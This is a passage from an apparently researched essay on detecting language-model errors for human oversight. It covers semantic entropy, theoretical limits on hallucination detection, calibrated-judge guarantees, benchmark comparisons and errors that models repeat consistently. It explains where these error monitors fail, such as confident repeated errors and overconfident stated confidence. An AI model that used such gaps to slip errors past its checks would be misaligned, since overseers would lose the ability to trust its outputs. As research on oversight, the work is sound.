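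Semantic entropy can detect some cases where a model lacks knowledge, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they say it captures only aleatoric uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. The model evidently lacked the information, and the entropy of its answers would be high. Entropy misses a lack of knowledge when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

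### Learning from true statements alone

A separate detector might do better if it could learn from examples of what is true. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies when this is possible in principle. It adapts the 1967 framework in which E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could identify a language from example sentences.

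In this version, a "language" is the set of all statements true in one possible world. The detector has a list of possible worlds and can look up whether a given statement is true in each one. An adversary secretly picks the real world, K, and the set G of statements the language model can produce. The adversary then shows the detector the statements true in K, one at a time. They can come in any order, and repeats are allowed, but each must appear eventually.

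After each statement, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates, that is, whether G contains at least one statement outside K. The detector can check whether a given statement belongs to G. It succeeds if, whatever the adversary chose, all its guesses are correct from some point on. It does not have to identify that point.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists exactly when a learner could work out from the same true statements which world is the real one. A learner that has identified the real world can serve as a detector by comparing the model's statements with that world. Conversely, a learner with a detector can identify the real world by treating each possible world as if it were a language model's output and running the detector on it. The learner eventually rules out any world that lacks one of the true statements, using the examples, and any world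 that contains false ones, using the detector. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which collections of worlds a learner can identify in this way, and few qualify.

A detector that is shown only true statements can never rule out a world in which more statements are true. For example, suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only the first n statements are true, and in one extra world they all are. The model can produce every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the extra one. The adversary repeats statement 1 until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates. The detector must eventually guess this, because otherwise it would fail in world 1. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats both until the detector makes the same guess again, then adds statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so this is the extra world, where the model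 never hallucinates, and the detector has guessed wrongly infinitely often.

Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which world i consists of the multiples of i, and say that no detector exists for it. This looks like a mistake, because the smallest number in world i is i, so a learner that always guesses the smallest number shown so far will eventually be right. The mistake does not affect the theorem.

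If the adversary must instead show every statement, true or false, with a correct label, a detector exists for any countable collection of worlds. It checks whether the model can produce any of the statements labelled false so far. Any falsehood the model can produce will eventually appear among them. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that labelled false statements are essential, and see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback.

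The theorem is little help where nobody can supply the labels. The detector in the proof recognises only falsehoods that someone has already labelled, and anyone who could label every statement would not need a detector. The theorem does not cover the case where a detector is trained on questions people can grade and then used on harder ones.

The negative result also rules out less than it appears to. The setting has no prompts, no errors in the training data and no limits on computing power. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make the detector's task easier, so failure here suggests that real detection is harder still. But they also require the detector to eventually be right, in every possible world, about whether the model can produce even one falsehood. An overseer deciding which answers to check needs much less than that, and an uncertainty score with an AUROC of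 0.8 would not contradict the theorem. The detector is also given only the statements the model can produce, without their probabilities, which most uncertainty scores use.

Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs and whether it can work when some labels are incorrect. They also suggest studying the easier task of detecting whether the share of false statements exceeds some threshold.

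### Errors that calibration makes unavoidable

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on how often certain models produce falsehoods. They call a model calibrated if the probability that it generates a piece of information matches, on average, how often such information occurs in the kind of text it was trained on. This differs from the usual sense of calibration, in which a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

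Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch and where, which no rule can predict. They assume that all the training data is true, that there are far more possible falsehoods than facts, and that, after training, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another.

The argument starts with the facts that appear only once among the n facts in the training data. Their share estimates the chance that the next fact from the same source will be one the model has never seen. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which McCabe and colleagues used for meanings missing from a sample. A calibrated model must give roughly that much probability to unseen statements. It cannot tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%,

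hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen once)/n − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts)/(number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

If half of all lunch posts appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunch stories it generates. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model, which has had no post-training, to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays.

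Kalai and Vempala also prove a version of the bound with weaker assumptions about unseen facts, but its error term grows with the amount of training data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version is uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination is not inevitable, despite the title of their paper. Their bound gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in references to books, which usually appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues add that a system could avoid all errors by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would not be calibrated in the special sense.

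More importantly for oversight, the bound does not limit how well anyone can detect a model's errors, only how rarely the model can make them. Kalai and Vempala say that their result is consistent with research that identifies hallucinations from a model's weights, probabilities or answers to further questions. To prove that the bound cannot be much improved, they construct a model that memorises the training facts and sometimes generates a random unseen statement instead.

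Suppose this model has seen 400 different facts and spreads 20% of its output evenly over a million unseen statements. Each memorised fact has a probability of 0.8/400, or 0.002, and each unseen statement has a probability of 0.2/1,000,000, which is 10,000 times smaller. The model hallucinates as often as the bound requires, but a threshold between these two probabilities would catch every falsehood.

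Real models are more complicated, but the birthday example suggests the same conclusion. Facts that appear once or never in the training data often lead to confabulations, which resampling can expose. The theorem doesn't cover learned misconceptions because it assumes that the training data is true.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a link between making errors and recognising them. They turn a model into a detector that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The detector's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random errors is at most half the model's own error rate, apart from terms that are usually small. A model that is wrong 20% of the time therefore yields a detector that is wrong at most about 10% of the time. However, an overseer has to catch the errors the model actually makes, and the model tends to give these higher probabilities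 than random errors.

Post-training can weaken the connection between the probability a model assigns to an answer and whether the answer is true. Both papers reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

### Guarantees from labelled examples

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) conjectures that a system without labels cannot prove that its confidence is calibrated without making assumptions about the cases it will encounter. The two-worlds argument makes this plausible. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. If the true answer to every question were reversed, the same outputs would be right only 20% of the time, and no one could tell from the outputs alone which case was real.

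A natural assumption is that new cases resemble cases people have already graded. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use it to guarantee how often an AI judge agrees with people. The judge sees two responses to a request and decides which is better. If its confidence c(x) in case x is at least λ, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it abstains. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement α, and the aim is

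P(judge agrees with people | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

To find λ, Jung and colleagues collect a calibration set, usually 500 cases with human verdicts. They start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human ones. From this count they compute an upper confidence bound on the true rate of disagreement. They then lower the threshold step by step and keep the last value before the bound exceeds α.

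Suppose the user tolerates 10% disagreement and wants the guarantee to hold with 90% probability. At one threshold, the system accepts 100 verdicts, of which 5 disagree with people. The observed rate is 5% and the upper bound is about 9%, so this threshold passes. At the next threshold, 16 of 200 accepted verdicts disagree. The observed rate of 8% is below the limit, but the upper bound of about 11% is above it, so the procedure goes back to the previous threshold.

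The guarantee holds for almost any confidence measure, but a poor measure makes the system abstain more often. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 was overconfident as a judge, so they developed a measure called Simulated Annotators. They prompt the judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. On one set of chatbot answers, this raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 and cut its calibration error by more than half.

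Jung and colleagues also connect several judges in a chain, starting with Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model. Cases it is unsure about go to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 is also unsure. Each judge has its own threshold. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times, randomly splitting the cases into calibration and test sets each time, and aimed for the guarantee to hold in at least 90% of runs.

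| Test set | Target agreement | Cases judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena (chatbot conversations) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (chatbot answers) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

When GPT-4 judged every case, it met none of these targets in any run. The upper confidence bound was also necessary, since only about half the runs succeeded when Jung and colleagues set GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate alone.

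The calibration set also accounts for errors the judge makes with high confidence, because it includes people's verdicts to compare with the judge's. If such errors are too common, no threshold works. Mistral-7B on its own could not reach 85% agreement on ChatArena at any threshold, so it judged no cases. The procedure can therefore limit how common confident errors are among the accepted verdicts, but it cannot identify them. The limit is also an average, so a judge could meet a 90% target overall and still disagree with people much more often on medical questions.

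The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues relaxed this requirement by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and testing on responses from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though at the 85% target it judged only 55.4% of cases. This was a mild change, because the requests and human verdicts still came from the same source. Moving to questions people cannot grade is a much bigger change, and nobody could check whether the guarantee still held.

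Even where the guarantee holds, it covers agreement with people rather than truth. In one example from Jung and colleagues, two responses explain who "Nicola Tesla" is. One correctly calls Tesla a great electrical engineer. The other is much longer, refers to Tesla as "she" and wrongly credits Tesla with discovering alternating current. All the human annotators preferred the longer response, so the AI judge's choice of the same response counts as a success.

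## Benchmark tests of error detection

No theorem rules out uncertainty scores that rank answers usefully, so researchers test how well the scores do this. They usually use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with answer keys. A model answers the questions, a person or program grades the answers, and the researchers check whether the wrong answers have higher uncertainty scores than the right ones.

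### The 2024 results for semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge from Wikipedia (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary-school arithmetic (SVAMP). They drew 400 test questions from each set, plus 400 more for methods that need training. Six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered every question in a single sentence. This made 30 combinations of model and question set. Some sets came with passages containing the answers, which the researchers left out because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study.

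| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well. The trained classifier did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets.

Farquhar and colleagues also inferred that confabulations are a principal category of error, because semantic entropy detected errors better than a trained classifier did. Semantic entropy is suited only to confabulations, while a classifier can in principle learn to spot any kind of error. But their classifier was simple and trained on a few hundred answers, so it could have done worse even if most errors were of other kinds.

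They then ran a small test of the version for longer texts, using the 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, of which 45 were false. Discrete semantic entropy had a clearly higher AUROC than P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. When the researchers used each method to decide which claims to discard, the remaining claims were most accurate with discrete semantic entropy, as long as they discarded no more than 20%. Beyond that point, P(True) did slightly better.

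These models all date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) improved with model size and suggested it might become more competitive in very capable models.

### Later tests of the same scores

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the closest to a repeat of the experiment on newer models, compares 16 uncertainty scores on 539 factual questions that each have one correct answer. Semantic entropy again had an AUROC of 0.79, averaged over five models. It reached 0.85 on Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.73 on GPT-4.1, the most accurate of the five. Asking GPT-4.1 for the probability that its answer was correct worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.92, although GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors to test this on. The same method had an AUROC of 0.69 on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

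Semantic entropy did less well in a broader benchmark. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using the same generated answers for every method. The table shows the AUROC on question answering for four open models.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
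| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on graded answers (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Several differences from the 2024 experiment could explain the drop. Li and colleagues sampled five answers instead of ten, and their questions included multiple choice, reading comprehension and a set built on misconceptions. The small samples may have contributed by making the entropy estimates noisy. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81, much higher than that of semantic entropy itself. The probe learns from many questions, so it could average out errors in the individual estimates.

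Performance also varied with the task. On arithmetic problems, semantic entropy was close to chance for both Llama models, at 0.51 and 0.52, while a method that checks whether sampled answers contradict the main one reached 0.81 and 0.77. When the models had to call software tools, the SAPLMA probe scored between 0.86 and 0.93. On summaries, no method scored above 0.70 for any of the four models. This is discouraging for oversight, because people use summaries to avoid reading the full document, and checking a summary requires reading it.

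The probe's good results were on questions very similar to those it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained it on graded answers from 60% of each dataset and tested it on another 20% of the same dataset. CCS, which looks for a direction in the activations that separates truth from falsehood without using labels, scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on question answering, so access to a model's activations was not enough by itself.

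### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare scores based on a model's output with probes that read its activations. The paper gives the example of a model naming Sydney as the capital of Australia as fluently as it would state a fact.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60 on four models, ranging from the small and old GPT-2 to Qwen2-7B. P(True) scored 0.44 to 0.64, and probes trained on whether the answers were correct scored 0.80 to 0.94. Cho and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' confidence in the misconceptions.

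The advantage was specific to misconceptions. On three more ordinary sets of questions and claims, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2-7B, about the same as a classifier that used the activations.

Cho and colleagues averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong answers, then classified each new answer by which average it was closer to. This simple classifier worked about as well as a trained probe. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the AUROC that the full dataset gave, which would help an overseer who can grade only a few answers.

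The comparison may exaggerate how well a model's own errors can be detected from its activations. Cho and colleagues supplied a right and a wrong answer to each question and recorded the activations as the model read them, instead of having the model write its own answers. A probe that detects a misconception in a supplied answer might not detect one that the model has just produced. The setup may also put semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because it scores questions and not particular answers.

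The probes also transferred badly to other datasets. When trained only on TruthfulQA, they had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on the three more ordinary datasets, depending on the model. On HaluEval they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rate wrong answers as more likely to be correct than right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the activations there did contain information about correctness, but in a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. Training on several datasets together raised the average on unseen datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models.

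### The stated confidence of frontier models

Companies that sell access to their best models often hide the token probabilities and activations, so many recent tests rely on the confidence that models state in their answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, kept private to prevent the models from training on them. It graded confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875.

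Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367 though it is one of Google's newer models. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so some of these differences reflect the models' knowledge.

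One group of questions concerned facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Most models stated a confidence of about 25% on these. They can evidently recognise plainly unanswerable questions, but an overseer also needs a warning when a model gives a wrong answer to a question that looks answerable.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

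The distribution of GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence matters more for routing than the average gap. When the evidence was buried, the model gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. If an overseer accepted those and sent the rest to a person, the person would see five answers, four of them wrong. The overseer would accept another 22 wrong answers unchecked.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six models' confidence on a task with no obvious way to look up the answer. The models had to match three short exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 did no better than guessing, with average confidence between 73% and 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but stated only 67% confidence. Five of the six models were no more accurate when they were more confident. Lee used only three texts, and the 17-year-old's was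 the most formal, so the experiment shows that confidence can fail to track accuracy but not how often this happens.

### Questions with many answers or none

*Why Don't You Know?* separates questions that have several good answers from those too vague to have a definite one. It includes three versions of each of its 539 questions: one with a single correct answer, one that accepts any of several, and one that leaves out context needed to answer it. People checked and edited every version.

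Uncertainty scores are too high when a question has several correct answers. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two, and a model may give each half the time. Its semantic entropy is then as high as if it were guessing between KRAS G12C and G12D when only one was correct. If a model gives N correct answers equally often, the entropy is ln N, even though the model is always right.

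On these questions, which have several valid answers, the average AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.79 to 0.72. It fell most for the larger models, dropping from 0.85 to 0.65 for Llama-3.3-70B but barely changing for Llama-3.1-8B. A possible reason is that a small model has often learned only one of the valid answers and repeats it, while a larger model has learned several and varies between them. If so, this problem will grow as models learn more. Stated confidence also performed poorly on these questions, with its AUROC for GPT-4.1 falling from 0.92 to 0.63.

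The five models usually picked one interpretation of a vague question and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. None of them asked for clarification more than 3.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 never did. The test counts any definite answer to a vague question as an error. On a mix of vague and clear questions, the average AUROC was 0.74 for semantic entropy and 0.66 for GPT-4.1's stated confidence.

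The newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same pattern on the scores that need only text. Their results are prediction rejection ratios, which measure how much discarding the most uncertain answers improves accuracy. Discarding answers at random gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score based on the average similarity between GPT-5.6's sampled answers fell from 0.62 on single-answer questions to 0.18 on questions with several answers. A score that counts the different meanings among the answers fell to −0.03, slightly worse than random discarding.

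A system that sends high-uncertainty answers to a person would waste the person's time on good answers to open questions, and accept confident answers to questions it had misunderstood. It should also ask the user to clarify when a question is vague, and search or consult an expert when it lacks knowledge.

These problems affect standard benchmarks too. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous. One such question is how many levels there are in Pac-Man, which could be 256 in total or the 21 before the difficulty stops rising. An error predictor based on semantic entropy estimated a 74% chance of a wrong answer to this question. That estimate fell to almost zero after the researchers added a model that estimates whether a question is ambiguous.

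With Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, this addition raised the rejection ratio for semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.76. Yet the ambiguity model was not very good at identifying ambiguity, with an AUROC of 0.62, and replacing its estimates with the dataset's ambiguity labels raised the ratio only to 0.67. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate of ambiguity is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The estimates may also contain information about errors that has little to do with ambiguity.

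### Graders and answer length

A benchmark result depends on how answers are graded. Researchers rarely grade thousands of answers by hand, so they use programs, which make mistakes.

An older kind of grader counts the words that an answer shares with the reference. Suppose the reference is "KRAS G12C" and a model writes "The drug sotorasib binds to a mutated protein known as KRAS G12C". The F1 score combines the proportion of reference words that appear in the answer (2 of 2) with the proportion of answer words that appear in the reference (2 of 12). Here it is 0.29, so a grader with a threshold of 0.5 marks the correct answer wrong. The answer also has a low total probability because it is long, so an uncertainty score based on that probability would get credit for detecting an error that does not exist.

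*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) documents this shared bias towards short answers. With graders based on word overlap or embeddings, counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive with real uncertainty scores. When a language model did the grading, the length counts ranked last. Comparisons that use a length-biased grader may therefore favour scores with the same bias.

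Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade sentence-length answers because word overlap failed on them, and they checked a sample of its grades by hand. *Why Don't You Know?* checked that its three versions of each question produced answers of similar length.

Language models disagree with other graders too. Staliūnaitė and colleagues graded the same answers with a small language model and with AlignScore, a program trained to assess factual consistency. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, Qwen3-14B was right 53% of the time according to the language model and 33% according to AlignScore. One disagreement was over whether "2001" is an acceptable answer when the reference says "2001 fiscal year". To account for the gap, nearly a fifth of the answers would have to change from right to wrong, which would also change every AUROC computed from the grades.

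The more accurate a model is, the more a test of its uncertainty scores depends on the accuracy of the grader, because even a few grading mistakes can be many compared with the number of wrong answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 98% of a sample of smaller models' answers to single-answer questions. If it also misgraded 2% of GPT-4.1's 539 answers, that would be about 11 incorrect grades, compared with only 28 answers marked wrong.

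### From a good ranking to a decision

An overseer cannot tell from a high AUROC alone how many answers to check. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and an uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.79. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the overseer would have to check about 420 answers to catch 80 of the errors, and about 340 of those answers would be right. The other 20 errors would be among the roughly 580 unchecked answers.

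This cuts the error rate among the unchecked answers from 10% to about 3.5%. Whether that is good enough depends on what a check costs and how much harm a missed error does, and AUROC measures neither. The remaining error rate would be acceptable for pub-quiz practice but might not be in a hospital.

The overseer could do this calculation only because the number of errors was known. Without an answer key, it can even be unclear whether a high score indicates a wrong answer or a right one. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the methods, including semantic entropy, scored right answers higher than wrong ones. Cherif could notice this and reverse the scores because the answers were graded, but an overseer without grades would have checked the right answers first.

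The mix of errors can also change. A score might have an AUROC of 0.9 for confabulations and 0.5 for errors that the model repeats in every sample. Its overall AUROC would be 0.8 if three quarters of the errors were confabulations but 0.6 if only one quarter were, with no change in the score or the model. Benchmark questions have settled answers, many of which appear often in training text. Questions that nobody can yet answer may produce a different mix, with more reasoning errors, and nobody can measure that mix without grading the answers.

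Uncertainty scores can still be useful when a model is less accurate. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models were much less accurate in the languages with less training text, but the error detectors' performance often fell several times less than accuracy did. However, a detector trained on activations from English answers did poorly in other languages unless it was also trained on graded answers in those languages.

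Mathematics offers a rare chance to test a model's stated confidence on questions that nobody has answered yet. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks working on them. The researchers excluded conjectures that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87. They checked successful solutions in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, although some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain.

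The model solved nine of the 87 conjectures, or 10%. Its stated probabilities were much too high, averaging 62%, which would have meant about 54 solutions. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for saying 50% every time. But ranking the conjectures by stated probability was useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, or 24%, and five of the other 70, or 7%. A mathematician with limited computing time would have done better to start with the conjectures the model rated most likely to be solved.

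The AUROC is imprecise because it is based on nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the real uncertainty is larger because some of the solved problems were closely related. The model also forecast whether it would find a solution, but an overseer reading a finished proof needs an estimate of whether that proof is correct. Khaitan and colleagues used Lean and separate checks, not the model's confidence, to judge finished proofs.

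## Experiments on errors a model repeats

Benchmarks usually give one AUROC for all of a model's errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) measures detection separately for wrong answers that vary between samples and those that stay the same.

Tan and colleagues used trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. A model first answered each question at temperature 0, which means it always picked the most likely token. Llama-3.1-70B graded the answers, and a manual check of 300 grades found only one disagreement. For each wrong answer, Tan and colleagues then drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all the samples had the same meaning as the original answer, and inconsistent if even one differed in meaning.

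The temperature affects how many errors count as self-consistent. Suppose one token decides the answer, and at temperature 1 a model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. Fifteen samples would then all be wrong 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong token's probability rises to about 0.99, and all 15 samples would be wrong 83% of the time. Some errors that repeat at temperature 0.5 would therefore vary at temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used.

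Tan and colleagues counted varying and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. These totals don't show whether the errors occurred on the same questions at each size. A larger model may learn the correct answers to some questions that a smaller one guesses at, and settle on wrong answers to others. Tan and colleagues don't establish the cause, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from fine-tuning.

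### Detection on matched test sets

To compare detection fairly, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and subject. Both had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, but in one set the wrong answers were all self-consistent, and in the other they all varied. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

| Score | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
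|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across four models and both subjects, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

This result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition of a self-consistent error. If every such error has zero entropy, no right answer can have a lower score, so the AUROC cannot be above 0.5. It falls below 0.5 when some right answers have entropy above zero. An AUROC of 0.46 would mean that about 92% of right answers also had zero entropy. Two of the eight results were slightly above 0.5, perhaps because Tan and colleagues computed the entropy from a separate set of ten samples, which could include an answer that differed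 from the rest.

The results for the other scores are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't force those scores to fail. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on varying ones. Probes did best, with 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when their training questions came from the same dataset. The activations therefore contain some information about errors that the model repeats every time. But training a probe requires graded answers, and the AUROC fell to 0.69 to 0.79 for probes trained on the other dataset.

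### How the mix of errors changes the average

If a share w of the wrong answers are self-consistent and the right answers stay the same, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = w × AUROC(self-consistent) + (1 − w) × AUROC(varying)

For example, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on other errors. If 20% of errors are self-consistent, the overall AUROC is 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.80. If 60% are self-consistent, it is about 0.63.

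A model could move from one case to the other just by improving. Suppose a small model makes 20 self-consistent errors and 80 varying ones. A larger model makes the same 20 but only 13 varying ones. The self-consistent share rises from 20% to about 60%, and the AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.63, even though the score detects each kind of error as well as before.

The overseer is still better off with the larger model, because fewer errors get through. If a check based on entropy catches 80% of the varying errors and none of the repeated ones, it misses 36 of the small model's 100 errors and about 23 of the larger model's 33. But it catches less than a third of the larger model's errors, so an overseer who expects it to work as well as it did on the small model will trust it too much.

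### How common repeated errors are

Farquhar and colleagues reply, in effect, that errors that vary between samples are common enough to matter. They call confabulations "a great source of error at present" and expect them to remain a substantial portion of failures as models improve, because there will still be cases that people cannot reliably supervise. But they tested only Llama 2 Chat, Falcon and Mistral models, plus GPT-4 for the biographies, and they inferred that such errors are common from how well semantic entropy worked, without counting them.

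Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured how often models repeat their errors, using 16 open models from GPT-J to Llama 3. They gave each model several versions of a multiple-choice question, for example with the options in a different order. They counted an answer as persistent if the model had at least an 80% chance of making the same choice on two randomly chosen versions. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, were persistent. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, many more errors were random, although the models' accuracy on the two sets was similar.

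The mix also differs between models that are about equally accurate. Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, but Llama-2 changed its answer to about 60% of the questions depending on the prompt, while Llama-3 did so for 31%.

One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. Llama-3-8B chose different drugs when the order of the options changed, so a user who asked twice might have noticed a problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, chose tetracycline every time. Unlike amoxicillin, tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy. Post-training may often make models repeat their errors in this way. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of instruction-tuned models' confident errors persisted across ten new samples.

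Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common detection methods detect consistency, not correctness. On three sets of questions, they tested whether the averages of four scores differed between persistent and random answers, and between right and wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant in 11 of 12 tests comparing persistent and random answers, and in 6 of 12 comparing right and wrong ones. None of the four scores separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA. The conclusion fits that set but is too strong for the other two, where the scores often differed between right and wrong answers. The tests compared only each model's average scores, which Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge could hide some predictive power.

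*MortarBench* (2026) tests newer models on questions about mortgage applications, giving each model two versions of the documents. When GPT-5.5 made an error on one version, it was 6.8 times as likely to make an error on the other. For a Gemini model, an error was 10.7 times as likely. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from stable false beliefs.

A model can be much more likely to err on a question it got wrong before, even if all its errors are guesses. Suppose a model always gets 90% of questions right and guesses on the other 10%, where each guess has a 70% chance of being wrong. After one error, the chance of another on the same question is 70%, because the question must be one the model guesses on. After a right answer, the chance of an error is only about 2%. The ratio is 31, higher than for any model in *MortarBench*. To tell whether repeated errors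 are guesses, researchers need to check whether the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

Consistency can even be a bad sign when comparing models. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models with more consistent application of concepts were more vulnerable to clinician-validated mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning concentrates errors, which may add to the problem.

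### Asking a second model

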